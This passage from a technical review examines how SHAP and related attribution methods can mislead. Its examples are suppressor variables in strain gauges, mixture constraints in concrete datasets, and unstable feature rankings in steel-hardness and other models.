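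A guarantee for larger changes requires a limit on how steeply the prediction can vary, because otherwise a sharp spike between two queries could go undetected. Under such a limit, the chance of missing a response falls exponentially with the number of random queries. In the paper's example with ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 model evaluations would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in those features moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but varying one feature in a strength model takes a few dozen predictions. The impossibility proof for SHAP and integrated gradients still holds under the steepness limit.

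Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all functions in some class that make the same prediction at an input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning roughly that its functions are less able to fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unrestricted depth. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but they become informative if the functions' steepness and curvature are limited. Teams could make published attributions more useful by also reporting how smooth or simple the model is, or by showing that the explanation holds throughout a region around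 the input.

Querying the model directly shows only how the model responds. Its prediction for a mix with 7 kg of superplasticiser may still be wrong, especially if the training data contain no similar mixes.

### A continuous model with misleading SHAP scores

Earlier examples of misleading SHAP scores mostly involved classifiers with class labels treated as numbers, so one could dismiss them as artificial. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct regression models with the same problem. Their main example is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a limit on how steeply its output can change. With one parameter set to 1/4, the model is

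$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases} x_1 & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ 2x_1-1 & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ x_1+7(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\ge 1\\ x_1+(x_1-1)(2-x_2) & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\ge 1\end{cases}$$

where both features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 2. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. If $x_1$ stays at 1, the prediction remains 1 for every value of $x_2$. If $x_2$ stays at 1, any change in $x_1$ changes the prediction. At this input, then, only the first feature matters.

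The exact Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. They come from the average prediction when the user fixes some features at 1 and lets the others vary:

| Features fixed at 1 | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing $x_1$ first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its score is 0. Fixing $x_2$ first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its score is 0.25.

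This function has kinks where its pieces meet. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to replace the kinks with polynomials in very narrow strips while preserving the averages, which gives models that are differentiable to any chosen order. Smoothness therefore does not prevent the problem. Sampling error and correlated features cannot be the cause either, because the scores are exact and the features are independent.

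Whether the scores are wrong depends on how the user interprets them. Shapley values average over the whole square, and the second feature does affect predictions away from (1, 1). The scores are misleading if a user takes them to show which feature matters at (1, 1), which is how many people interpret a local explanation. The paper proves that such models exist but does not measure how often training produces them. The factor of 7 makes the cancellation exact, which would rarely happen in a trained model.

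### The drift channel of a strain gauge

Even a perfectly understood model can have attributions that mislead about the world. A strain gauge is a thin resistor glued to a structure. Its resistance changes when the structure stretches, but also when the temperature changes, so the reading $r$ is the true strain $s$ plus a thermal drift $t$. A second channel $d$ measures only the drift, for example with an identical gauge on an unloaded piece of the same metal. If load and temperature vary independently, the drift is independent of the strain. The exact model for predicting strain is

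$$f(r,d) = r - d = (s+t) - t = s.$$

Suppose the strain is 100 microstrain (millionths of the original length) and the drift is 20. The reading is then 120, and the model correctly predicts 100. With a reference value of zero for both inputs, SHAP and integrated gradients assign +120 to the reading and −20 to the drift channel. Yet predicting the strain from the drift channel alone would be no more accurate than guessing the average.

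Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. A model without the drift channel would be off by 20 here. But the −20 is not evidence that warm structures are under less strain, because warming this structure raises the reading and the drift channel equally and leaves the prediction unchanged.

Suppressors can rank high, so ignoring low-ranked features does not solve the problem. If strain and drift are normally distributed with mean zero and drift has four times the standard deviation of strain, the global SHAP scores of the two channels differ by only 3%. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where a linear model gives the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

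They derive formulas for attribution scores in a two-feature classification problem with a similar structure. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and SHAP all give the suppressor non-zero scores. So do conditional Shapley values, which average over the missing features given the values of the known ones. In the strain example, suppose strain and drift follow identical bell curves centred on zero. From a reading of 120 alone, the estimated strain is 60, since half of the reading is probably drift. Learning that the drift is only 20 raises the estimate to 100. The conditional method therefore gives +80 to the reading and +20 to the drift channel, so the suppressor's score changes sign but is still not zero.

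The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used the statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, calculates the covariance of each feature with the model's output. The drift channel's covariance with $r-d$ is zero because the subtraction removes the drift from the output.

### Defining a correct explanation

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's influence on a model from its statistical relation to the target. They propose that a feature should be called important only if it has such a relation. This requirement became the statistical association property, which an attribution method has if a significantly non-zero score for a feature always implies that the feature and the target are statistically dependent. SHAP and integrated gradients lack this property,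 as the drift channel proves.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that this failure stems from how explanation methods are developed. Researchers usually invent an algorithm and then look for uses, without defining what a correct explanation would be. Importance then means whatever the algorithm computes, so nobody can say when the algorithm is wrong. Conditions such as completeness are useful sanity checks, but the scores of +120 and −20 satisfy them and can still lead readers to a false conclusion about strain.

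A common test of an explanation is to remove a highly ranked feature and see whether the model gets worse. This does not catch the problem either because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, removing a suppressor also makes the model worse. Expert judgement can also fail, since a specialist who knows that drift is unrelated to strain might see drift's score and reject a model that is exactly right.

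They propose starting with what the user needs to know, turning that into a formal problem, and only then designing a method. The method would need both mathematical analysis and tests on artificial data with known answers. Different users would need different definitions. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know whether the model depends on the drift channel, which it does, but a structural engineer who wants to know what accompanies high strain needs a different answer.

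The general argument is convincing, but the association property is too strict as a universal requirement, because it tests features one at a time and can reject those that matter only in combination. For example, suppose two magnets are placed end to end, and the pole that each turns toward the other is random. Whether they attract or repel depends on both orientations together, and neither orientation alone is associated with the outcome. A method with the property would have to give both orientations a score of zero, although turning either magnet around reverses the force.

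### Replies and partial remedies

The scores +120 and −20 correctly describe the function $r-d$. The model does subtract 20, which is useful to an engineer who knows what the second channel measures. The strain example shows only that "the model uses drift" does not imply "drift is associated with strain", let alone that changing the temperature would change the strain. This defence of attribution is weaker in the superplasticiser example, where the mistaken conclusion is about the model itself.

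Another correct reply is that worst-case theorems do not show how often attributions fail. Training does not produce functions at random, and a strength model with a smooth, steadily rising response to cement may never behave like model B. A team that relies on the response having this shape should check it by plotting predictions against cement content. For suppressors, the team should check whether the feature has any association with the measured target, although features can also matter only in combination.

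Causal knowledge can remove some of the errors. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the suppressor problem to what happens when we condition on a variable with two causes. Strain and drift are independent, but once we know that the reading is 120, a larger drift implies a smaller strain. Statisticians call this collider bias. The paper's method, whose name is short for "causal context Shapley", measures the importance of a feature $X_j$ for a target $Y$ in the context of other features $S$ as

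$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)],$$

and averages this over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. The notation $do(S)$ means that someone sets those features from outside instead of observing them. Forcing the gauge to display 120 breaks its link to both strain and drift, so the drift then reveals nothing about the strain.

In the strain example with equal variation, if the drift channel is treated as the drift itself, the method gives the reading a score of +80 and the drift channel a score of 0. Martin and Haufe prove more generally that a feature with no connection to the target always scores zero. This is because setting a variable from outside removes the causal arrows into it and so cannot create a new connection between a feature and the target. However, the method does not satisfy completeness in this example, because the scores add up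 to 80 and the prediction is 100.

In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values gave a high body-mass index negative relevance, as if it protected against the disease, and cc-Shapley corrected the sign. In real cell measurements, cc-Shapley also preserved a protein's weak positive association with its target, while the ordinary values were mixed or negative.

A researcher using cc-Shapley must know which variables cause which, and usually cannot learn this from data alone. The protein test relied on a causal graph that biologists had already worked out. The method also needs two fitted models for every feature and context, and the number of contexts grows exponentially with the number of features. Analysing a steel dataset with twenty composition and processing variables would take a lot of computation even if metallurgists agreed on the causal graph.

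cc-Shapley scores also do not support a causal claim about the feature they describe. The method intervenes on the other features but only observes the one being scored. The strain gauge reading scores +80 because it is informative about strain, but altering the reading would not change the strain. The related do-Shapley method intervenes on the scored feature as well. It would give both channels a score of zero, which is correct for someone who wants to change the strain but does not help someone who wants to measure it.

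## Concrete strength: explaining mixtures whose ingredients cannot vary alone

As Li and colleagues note, the most widely used open dataset on concrete was compiled nearly thirty years ago by I-Cheng Yeh, who used it to train neural networks. It holds 1,030 measurements of compressive strength, each with eight inputs. Seven are the amounts of ingredients, in kilograms per cubic metre of concrete: cement, blast-furnace slag, fly ash, water, superplasticiser, coarse aggregate (gravel or crushed stone) and fine aggregate (sand). Slag and fly ash are industrial by-products that can replace part of the cement. The eighth input is the specimen's age in days.

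The recipe is known to affect the strength, not the other way round. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) therefore includes the dataset in a benchmark of known causes and effects. A SHAP plot is still not a list of ways to make concrete stronger, because the ingredients share a fixed volume and changing one means changing at least one other.

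### From SHAP plots to design advice

Chakma, Zhou and Chakma (2025), in *Mechanical Strength Prediction of Steel-Polypropylene Fiber-Based High-Performance Concrete*, draw design advice directly from a SHAP plot. They collected 703 strength measurements of fibre-reinforced concrete, and their best model, a combination of tree ensembles, reached an $R^2$ of 0.994 on the test rows. Mixes with more silica fume, a very fine powder, had higher SHAP scores for it. The team concludes that "elevated silica fume levels improve compressive strength" and recommends the models for optimising mix design. A designer also needs to know whether the extra silica fume should replace cement or sand, which the plot does not show.

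In *Interpretable machine learning for predicting splitting strength of asphalt concrete*, Xing, Tan and colleagues (2026) used SHAP curves to derive thresholds for making asphalt concrete stronger, such as an asphalt content below 5.4%. Asphalt concrete is a paving material in which bitumen holds the aggregate together. The curves came from their most accurate model, TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on many synthetic tables. Near the end of the paper, the team cautions that SHAP "describes model-learned associations rather than causal mechanisms" and calls the thresholds empirical guidance. The abstract gives the thresholds without this caution.

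Some of these thresholds are hard to meet together. Three of the inputs are the percentages of aggregate that pass through sieves with openings of 2.36, 4.75 and 9.5 mm. The recommendation is for more than 37% to pass the 2.36 mm sieve and less than 45% to pass the 4.75 mm sieve. Everything that passes the finer sieve also passes the coarser one, so less than 8% of the aggregate could be between the two sizes, compared with an average of about 14% in the database. Curves that each show one input don't reveal whether the data contain any mixes like the recommended one.

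He, Li and Gong (2026) are more cautious in *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration*. They gathered 3,053 strength records from 136 studies of alkali-activated slag, which hardens by reacting with an alkaline solution and needs no cement. When the model's only inputs were mix proportions and age, coarse aggregate, such as gravel, had modestly negative SHAP scores. The scores became weakly positive after the team added curing conditions, specimen size and other inputs. Laboratories usually cast mixes with coarse aggregate into larger specimens (the correlation was 0.79), and larger specimens tend to break at lower stress. Coarse aggregate had therefore probably served as a proxy for specimen size in the first model. The team also warns that scores for the slag's correlated oxides "should not be interpreted as direct causal rankings".

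### A creep model with reversed signs

Creep is the slow deformation of concrete under a constant load. *Triple Attention Transformer Architecture for Time-Dependent Concrete Creep Prediction* (Dokduea, Tangchirapat and Youwai, 2025) trains a transformer neural network to predict creep day by day. The inputs are the creep so far and three properties of the concrete: compressive strength, density and Young's modulus, which measures stiffness. SHAP ranked Young's modulus first among the three properties and gave it mostly positive scores in stiff concretes, as if stiffness increased creep.

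The team calls this relationship "counterintuitive" and suggests that complex effects of the stress history may explain it. But in their scatter plots, stiffer concretes crept less. The sign for density is also reversed, since denser concretes crept more in the data but mostly received negative SHAP scores. The team accepts those scores as consistent with established mechanics. Both reversals more likely occur because the three properties are related, so the network may use one to correct for another, much as the strain model used its drift channel.

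The model's test $R^2$ of 0.999 does not make the explanation more credible. The team fitted a smooth three-parameter curve to each specimen's measurements and trained the network on 160 daily points from each curve. The network therefore mainly had to continue smooth curves. The test set had 528 points, which is not a multiple of 160, so it probably included days from specimens that also appeared in training.

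The three properties may hardly have mattered to the predictions. Young's modulus had an average absolute score of 0.024. If the score is in the same unit as the network's output, it equals 24 microstrain, while the median creep after 160 days was about 800 microstrain.

### A cubic metre has to add up

Each row of Yeh's dataset describes one cubic metre of concrete. The volumes of the ingredients and of any trapped air must therefore satisfy

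$$\sum_i \frac{m_i}{\rho_i} + V_{\text{air}} = 1,$$

where $m_i$ is the mass of ingredient $i$ in kilograms and $\rho_i$ is its density in kilograms per cubic metre. Adding 20 kg of water takes up 20 litres. If the water displaces aggregate with a density of 2,650 kg per cubic metre, 53 kg of aggregate must go. If it displaces cement, which has a density of about 3,150, the loss is 63 kg. The table shows the options for a simple mix without air:

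| Change | Cement (kg) | Water (kg) | Aggregate (kg) | Water-to-cement ratio | Volume (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 180 | 1,921 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 20 kg of water replaces aggregate | 300 | 200 | 1,868 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 20 kg of water replaces cement | 237 | 200 | 1,921 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 20 kg of water added to the batch, then amounts recalculated per m³ | 294 | 196 | 1,883 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
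| 20 kg more water, all else equal | 300 | 200 | 1,921 | 0.67 | 1.02 |

Nobody can make the mix in the last row, because it puts 1.02 cubic metres of material into one cubic metre. A regressor will still predict a strength for it.

Mooij and colleagues noted in 2014 that adding water to a mixture in this dataset lowers the amount of every other component. They still regard changes to a single ingredient as a reasonable approximation, which is good enough for their benchmark because it concerns only the direction of cause and effect. The approximation is too rough for a designer, who needs to know how large the effect is. In the earlier two-ingredient model, the extra water lowers the predicted strength from 40 to 36 MPa if it replaces aggregate, and to 31 MPa if it replaces cement.

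Including both a ratio and the quantities that determine it as inputs can make the problem worse. Chakma and colleagues include water, the water-to-binder ratio and the amount of each binder. A method that changes only the water may then run the model on a mix with 200 kg of water, 450 kg of binder and a ratio of 0.30, although 200 divided by 450 is 0.44.

Choosing different inputs reduces the problem that ingredients cannot vary alone. He and colleagues express the ingredients as ratios to the slag, so adding water changes only the water-to-slag ratio. Some combinations are still impossible because the alkaline solution also contains water. The team generated 144,144 candidate mixes, then removed 4,464 whose masses did not balance and another 85,025 that were too far from the experimental data, leaving 38% of the candidates.

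### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

A Shapley calculation needs a prediction for cases where only some of the inputs, a set $S$, are known. There are two common ways to fill in the others:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{-S}$ the remaining inputs. The marginal version takes the remaining inputs from random rows of the data, regardless of the known values. It may combine the water of a very wet mix with the cement and aggregate of a dry one, so that the ingredients add up to more than a cubic metre. The conditional version averages only over mixes that have the known values, so a high water content comes with less of some other ingredient.

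Most SHAP software uses the marginal version by default, but that version's scores depend partly on predictions for impossible mixes, where no measurements constrain the model. Two models that agree on every real mix can therefore get different scores.

The conditional version mostly avoids impossible mixes, but it can credit an input that the model ignores. Gnasso (2026) demonstrates this in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* with the model $f = 2x_1 + x_3$. All inputs have a variance of 1, and $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$, which the model does not use. An input's importance is the share of the variance in the predictions that it accounts for, averaged over all orders in which the inputs can become known.

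The term $2x_1$ contributes a variance of 4. In the marginal version, all of it goes to $x_1$. In the conditional version, learning $x_2$ first accounts for $0.8^2 \times 4 = 2.56$, because $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ adds nothing. The average of these two values, 1.28, goes to $x_2$, and the remaining 2.72 goes to $x_1$.

Gnasso concludes that the two versions measure different things and that neither is better in general. The marginal value describes how the output changes when someone types a different number into the model, so it suits a claim about the model. The conditional value describes what we learn about the prediction from knowing an input, which is closer to a claim about association, though still with predicted rather than measured strength. Neither value describes how adding water changes the strength of actual concrete.

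Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable from one model to another. In the asphalt study by Xing and colleagues, the 4.75 mm sieve accounted for 23% of the total SHAP importance in TabPFN but only 1% in XGBoost, while the 9.5 mm sieve accounted for 12% in TabPFN and 33% in XGBoost. The three sieve inputs together account for 43% in TabPFN and 37% in XGBoost, and for between 31% and 43% across all six models. Because the total importance of the aggregate's size distribution is fairly consistent across models but its division among the sieves is not, a single score for the group would be more informative than three separate ones.

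### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) is a method that avoids large jumps away from the data. It produces a curve instead of a score. For water, we divide its range into narrow intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, z_2, \dots$ and sort the real mixes into them. For each mix, we run the model twice, with the water set to the lower and the upper edge of its interval and the other inputs unchanged. We then average the differences within each interval and add up the averages:

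$$\mathrm{ALE}(z_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \Big[f\big(z_k, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big) - f\big(z_{k-1}, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)\Big].$$

$N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ mixes in interval $k$, and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ is all inputs of mix $i$ except water. Software then shifts the curve so that its average is zero. An input that does not affect the model's predictions gets a flat curve, even if it is correlated with one that does.

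In one study, He and colleagues used ALE and SHAP to examine the effect of the alkali dose, measured as sodium oxide. According to SHAP, higher doses generally went with higher predicted strength. The ALE curve showed an optimum, beyond which more alkali raised the predicted strength only slightly or lowered it. When they ran the model directly on pastes with different doses, the predicted strength peaked at doses between 5% and 9% of the slag's mass. A designer who relied on the general trend in the SHAP scores could have chosen a dose past that peak.

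With kilograms per cubic metre as inputs, however, ALE still adds water without removing anything. An interval 5 kg wide overfills the cubic metre by only 0.5%, so the model is evaluated close to mixes in its training data. But the errors accumulate along the curve, because the rise or fall between 150 and 200 kg of water is a sum of small steps in which the ingredient replaced by water is never specified.

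### Confidence intervals for the concrete dataset

Most SHAP rankings have no measure of statistical uncertainty. Gnasso's method, from September 2026, gives confidence intervals for conditional importance. It splits the data into three parts. For each part, it uses the other two to estimate the joint distribution of the inputs, then uses that distribution to draw plausible values for the unknown inputs. It repeats this for 30 random orders of the inputs and calculates the standard error from the variation between rows.

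The method uses the squared gap between the full prediction and an average over 20 random draws. Because that average is noisy, squaring the gap directly would give a value that is too large on average. Gnasso avoids this bias by splitting the draws into two batches of ten, computing the gap for each batch, and multiplying the two gaps.

Gnasso applied the method to a gradient-boosted tree ensemble and 800 rows of Yeh's dataset. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors:

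| Input | Conditional importance (MPa²) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 107.9 | 96.8 to 118.9 |
| Cement | 64.7 | 54.3 to 75.2 |
| Water | 38.4 | 33.3 to 43.5 |
| Superplasticiser | 20.8 | 16.7 to 24.9 |
| Fine aggregate | 12.1 | 8.2 to 15.9 |
| Slag | 10.0 | 7.0 to 13.0 |
| Coarse aggregate | 7.7 | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Fly ash | 5.3 | 2.8 to 7.7 |

The importances are in MPa² because they divide up the variance of the predictions. They sum to about 267 MPa², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 MPa. Age accounts for 40% of the total. The top four inputs are clearly separated, but the intervals of neighbouring inputs in the bottom half overlap, so their order is uncertain.

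These intervals may be too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. In Gnasso's simulations with 500 rows and independent inputs, this share was between 91% and 96%. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, it fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. These percentages come from 60 repetitions, so each could be off by several points, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Larger samples do not correct the intervals, because the standard error understates the variation when one input almost determines another.

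The ingredients of concrete are close to that situation even if no two have a correlation of 0.9, because the volumes of any six nearly determine the volume of the seventh. The standard error also assumes that the 800 rows are independent, but the dataset lists many mixes several times at different ages. For strongly correlated inputs, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group or estimating the variance by resampling the data.

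All eight inputs have importance significantly above zero, but this does not show that the model uses all eight. In the simulation with $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, the conditional method gave the unused $x_2$ significant importance in all 60 repetitions. Gnasso describes the results as statements of "model-internal feature use", which is hard to reconcile with that simulation. His claim that the results do not answer a causal question is better supported.

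### What would support a causal claim

A causal claim about a mixture has to specify a replacement, such as "replacing 53 kg of aggregate with 20 kg of water, with the cement, the additives and the age unchanged, lowers the strength by 4 MPa". It is easy to work out what a model predicts for this change by running it on both mixes. For small changes, the effect of each added kilogram of water is

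$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} - 2.65\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a},$$

where $w$ is the mass of water and $a$ the mass of aggregate. If the gradient is −0.20 MPa per kilogram for water and −0.02 for aggregate, the combined effect is about −0.15 MPa. This is still a claim about the model, but at least it concerns concrete that someone could make.

The most direct evidence would come from a designed mixture experiment. A laboratory would make a series of mixes with the same total volume and the same amount of cement, replacing aggregate with water in several steps. In a second series, water could replace cement instead. The laboratory would use the same batch of cement throughout, cast several specimens of each mix and randomise the casting order. It would also need a rule for superplasticiser, since dry mixes are hard to compact without it. If the dose rises as the water falls, the experiment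 measures the joint effect of both changes.

With existing data, the same claim requires a causal model that states what replaces what and why the original researchers chose the amounts they did. He and colleagues describe industrial concrete data in which superplasticiser has a strong positive correlation with strength. High-strength mixes in these data often have little water, and producers add superplasticiser to keep them workable. A model without water content as an input could attribute the effect of low water content to the superplasticiser. Including water content solves that problem, but variables missing from the dataset can still cause the same kind of error. If producers also use better cement in their low-water mixes and nobody recorded its quality, the estimated effect of water will include part of the effect of the cement.

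## Steel hardness: accurate models that rank their inputs differently

The asphalt models differed widely in how importance was split among three correlated sieves. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels* allows a closer look at this kind of disagreement. Karamov and Karamov (2026) trained seven models five times each, then tested them on a steel left out of the training data.

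### Correcting a shallow indent

A nanoindenter presses a diamond tip into a surface and records the load and the depth. Hardness is the maximum load divided by the area of contact. Shallow indents are the only option for thin layers and other small volumes, but they make metals look too hard. In the softest steel of the study, the average hardness was 3.73 gigapascals (GPa) at a load of 5 millinewtons (mN) and 2.00 GPa at 350 mN. The Nix–Gao relation describes this indentation size effect as

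$$H^2 = H_0^2\left(1+\frac{h^*}{h_c}\right),$$

where $H$ is the measured hardness, $h_c$ the contact depth, $H_0$ the hardness that a very deep indent would show, and $h^*$ a length that depends on the tip and the metal. To fit it, an engineer needs deep indents in the same material, which a thin layer doesn't allow. When Karamov and Karamov fitted the relation to shallow indents alone, it overestimated a steel's hardness by 3.1 GPa.

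They therefore trained models to predict the high-load hardness from a single indent. The training data came from three steels with high-load hardnesses of 2.0, 3.6 and 6.5 GPa. They used 703 indents for training and kept 79 for testing. All indents in a steel share one target value, so the hundreds of rows contain only three different targets. They used a fourth steel (6.1 GPa, 346 indents) to test whether the models work on a new material.

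Five of the models predict the hardness directly from 21 inputs: ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), a random forest, XGBoost and two plain neural networks. Two physics-constrained networks instead predict a correction $q$ and then calculate

$$\hat H = \frac{H_{\text{app}}}{\sqrt{1+q}},$$

where $H_{\text{app}}$ is the apparent hardness of the indent. For the 3.73 GPa reading above, the right correction is about 2.5. The formula imitates the Nix–Gao relation, but the network can choose $q$ within wide limits and need not make it depend on depth in the same way. One constrained network has the same 21 inputs as the other models. The other bases $q$ on eight descriptors of depth, energy and the shape of the loading curve.

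| Model | Held-out indents in the training steels (GPa) | Fourth steel | Medium steel, when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.29 | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| Random forest | 0.19 | 10.2% | 24% |
| XGBoost | 0.18 | 8.5% | 24% |
| Plain network with a narrow middle layer | 0.21 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Plain network with two wide layers | 0.24 | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| Constrained network, 21 inputs | 0.23 | 3.7% | 6.5% |
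| Constrained network, 8 descriptors | 0.23 | 4.8% | 7.3% |

The first error column gives the root mean square error, and the others give the average percentage error. The tree ensembles were the most accurate models on steels in their training data but the least accurate on new steels. They may have learned largely to identify the training steels. When the team trained the models without the softest steel, which has a hardness of 2.0 GPa, the tree ensembles predicted between 3.6 and 3.9 GPa for it at every load, close to the lowest hardness in the training data.

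### Attributions over five training runs

Karamov and Karamov calculated SHAP scores for five of the models and repeated the analysis with five random seeds. The seed sets a network's initial weights, the random sampling inside a tree ensemble and the random changes used to create extra training rows.

In the random forest, three inputs accounted for 87% of the total absolute score, averaged over the seeds: the ratio of hardness to elastic modulus ($H/E_r$), the maximum load divided by the squared contact stiffness ($P_{\max}/S^2$), and the share of the work that goes into permanent deformation. These were the top three inputs in every seed. XGBoost relied on the same three and on hardness itself. The plain network with the narrow layer spread its scores over more inputs, led by $H/E_r$, hardness, maximum load, $P_{\max}/S^2$ and contact area. Its ranking also varied more from seed to seed.

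The random forest's explanations were the most stable, but it was the worst model on the fourth steel, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a model's explanations. The five forests were trained on the same three steels and differed only in their random seed, so they can all learn the same patterns that fail on other steels.

In the constrained network with eight descriptors, the apparent hardness accounted for 57% of the attribution for the predicted hardness. Much of this share comes from the formula. If the network had learned nothing and always produced the same $q$, the apparent hardness would account for 100%. Oh and Jin make the general point that when researchers build a structure into a model, a faithful explanation may reflect that structure, which the researchers assumed rather than discovered.

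The scores for $q$ are more informative because they describe the part that the network learned. Depth, scaled from 0 to 1, had the highest score at 28%. The loading exponent, which describes the shape of the loading curve, was second at 18%. In the constrained network with 21 inputs, the loading exponent ranked first for every seed.

Karamov and Karamov also retrained the eight-descriptor network without some of its inputs. Without depth, its error on the fourth steel rose from 4.8% to 9.3%, which is consistent with depth's high score. The network consistently uses the loading exponent, which ranked among the top three inputs in all five seeds, but it was almost as accurate when retrained without that exponent and a second shape exponent. Its error rose only to 5.1%, a change about as large as the variation between seeds.

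### One calibration behind several inputs

A nanoindenter doesn't measure the contact area. Software calculates it from the depth with an area function, which the team calibrated on fused silica, a glass with known properties. The area $A_c$ then enters several inputs:

$$H=\frac{P_{\max}}{A_c},\qquad E_r=\frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{A_c}},\qquad \frac{H}{E_r}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{P_{\max}}{S\sqrt{A_c}},\qquad \frac{H}{E_r^2}=\frac{4}{\pi}\,\frac{P_{\max}}{S^2}.$$

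The contact area cancels only in the last expression, so three of the plain network's five leading inputs ($H/E_r$, hardness and the area itself) depend on the calibration.

The calibration matters most for shallow indents because the tip is slightly rounded. At 5 mN, the calibrated area is 1.9 to 3.2 times that of a perfectly sharp tip, and it may still be wrong. A steel's elastic modulus should not depend on depth, but the measured values were 186 to 223 GPa at the highest loads and 217 to 250 GPa at the lowest. Since $E_r$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{A_c}$, a modulus that is 10% too high would imply an area about 17% too small and a hardness about 21% too high.

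A model can use such an error because an unusually high modulus indicates a shallow indent, which needs a larger correction. Any input that contains the modulus may therefore get a high score. That score would partly reflect one diamond tip and its calibration, and a laboratory with a different tip might get another ranking for the same steels. But $H/E_r$ also has physical meaning, because it is related to how much metal piles up around the tip. SHAP gives the input one score and cannot separate these two uses. The team added random area errors of about 2% to some training rows, but the modulus readings suggest that the real errors could be much larger.

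The definition of the target can also affect the scores. The target is the hardness at the highest load, so an indent made at that load needs no correction. The constrained network with 21 inputs has the load as an input and can learn this. At the fourth steel's highest load, it predicted 6.01 GPa on average, close to the target of 6.08 GPa, while the network without the load predicted 5.67 GPa. Some of the load's importance probably comes from the choice of target rather than the behaviour of steel.

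### Many good models for one dataset

The statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001 how many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, define the set of good models, apart from a penalty for complexity, as

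$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[\ell(f,X,Y)]\le\epsilon\},$$

which means all models in a class $\mathcal F$ whose expected loss $\ell$ is no more than a chosen limit $\epsilon$.

Two of the steel descriptors show how such a set can contain models with conflicting explanations. Both are ratios of depths, and their correlation is 0.999. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two ratios after standardisation, and compare the models $2u$, $u+v$ and $2v$. The predictions of the first and last typically differ by 0.09, which is small compared with the predictions' standard deviation of 2. The models would be hard to distinguish using a small, noisy dataset, but SHAP attributes the first model's predictions entirely to $u$, splits the second's between $u$ and $v$, and attributes the third's entirely to $v$.

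Rankings can also differ when the features are independent. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes several accurate models of a credit score calculated from a known sum of four independent features. The models' SHAP scores differed, and sometimes the order of the features did too. However, the formula makes a change in order likely, because the features' average absolute contributions are 37.5, 31.3, 25 and 24 points, and a small error can swap the last two. In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek (2023) gives a more striking example by constructing a dataset on which four models perform practically equally well but describe different relationships.

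Neural networks seem especially prone to this variation. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the five highest-ranked features across 20 training runs per model. The average overlap between two runs (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree ensembles but 0.38 for a neural network. Two runs of the network typically shared two or three of their top five features. The turbine networks discussed later also differ from one another.

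*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree ensembles and a linear classifier on 24 datasets, using only test cases where all five models predicted the same class. For each case and each pair of models, the paper calculated the Spearman correlation of the SHAP scores, which is 1 if the features come in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the linear model. In a further comparison, pairs of neural networks averaged 0.55, lower than pairs of tree ensembles (0.72) or linear models (0.83).

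The gap arises partly because a linear model cannot represent interactions between features. Its score for a feature never depends on the values of the other features, whereas a tree ensemble's score can. Thackshanaramana argues that if the features interact, the gap persists even with unlimited data.

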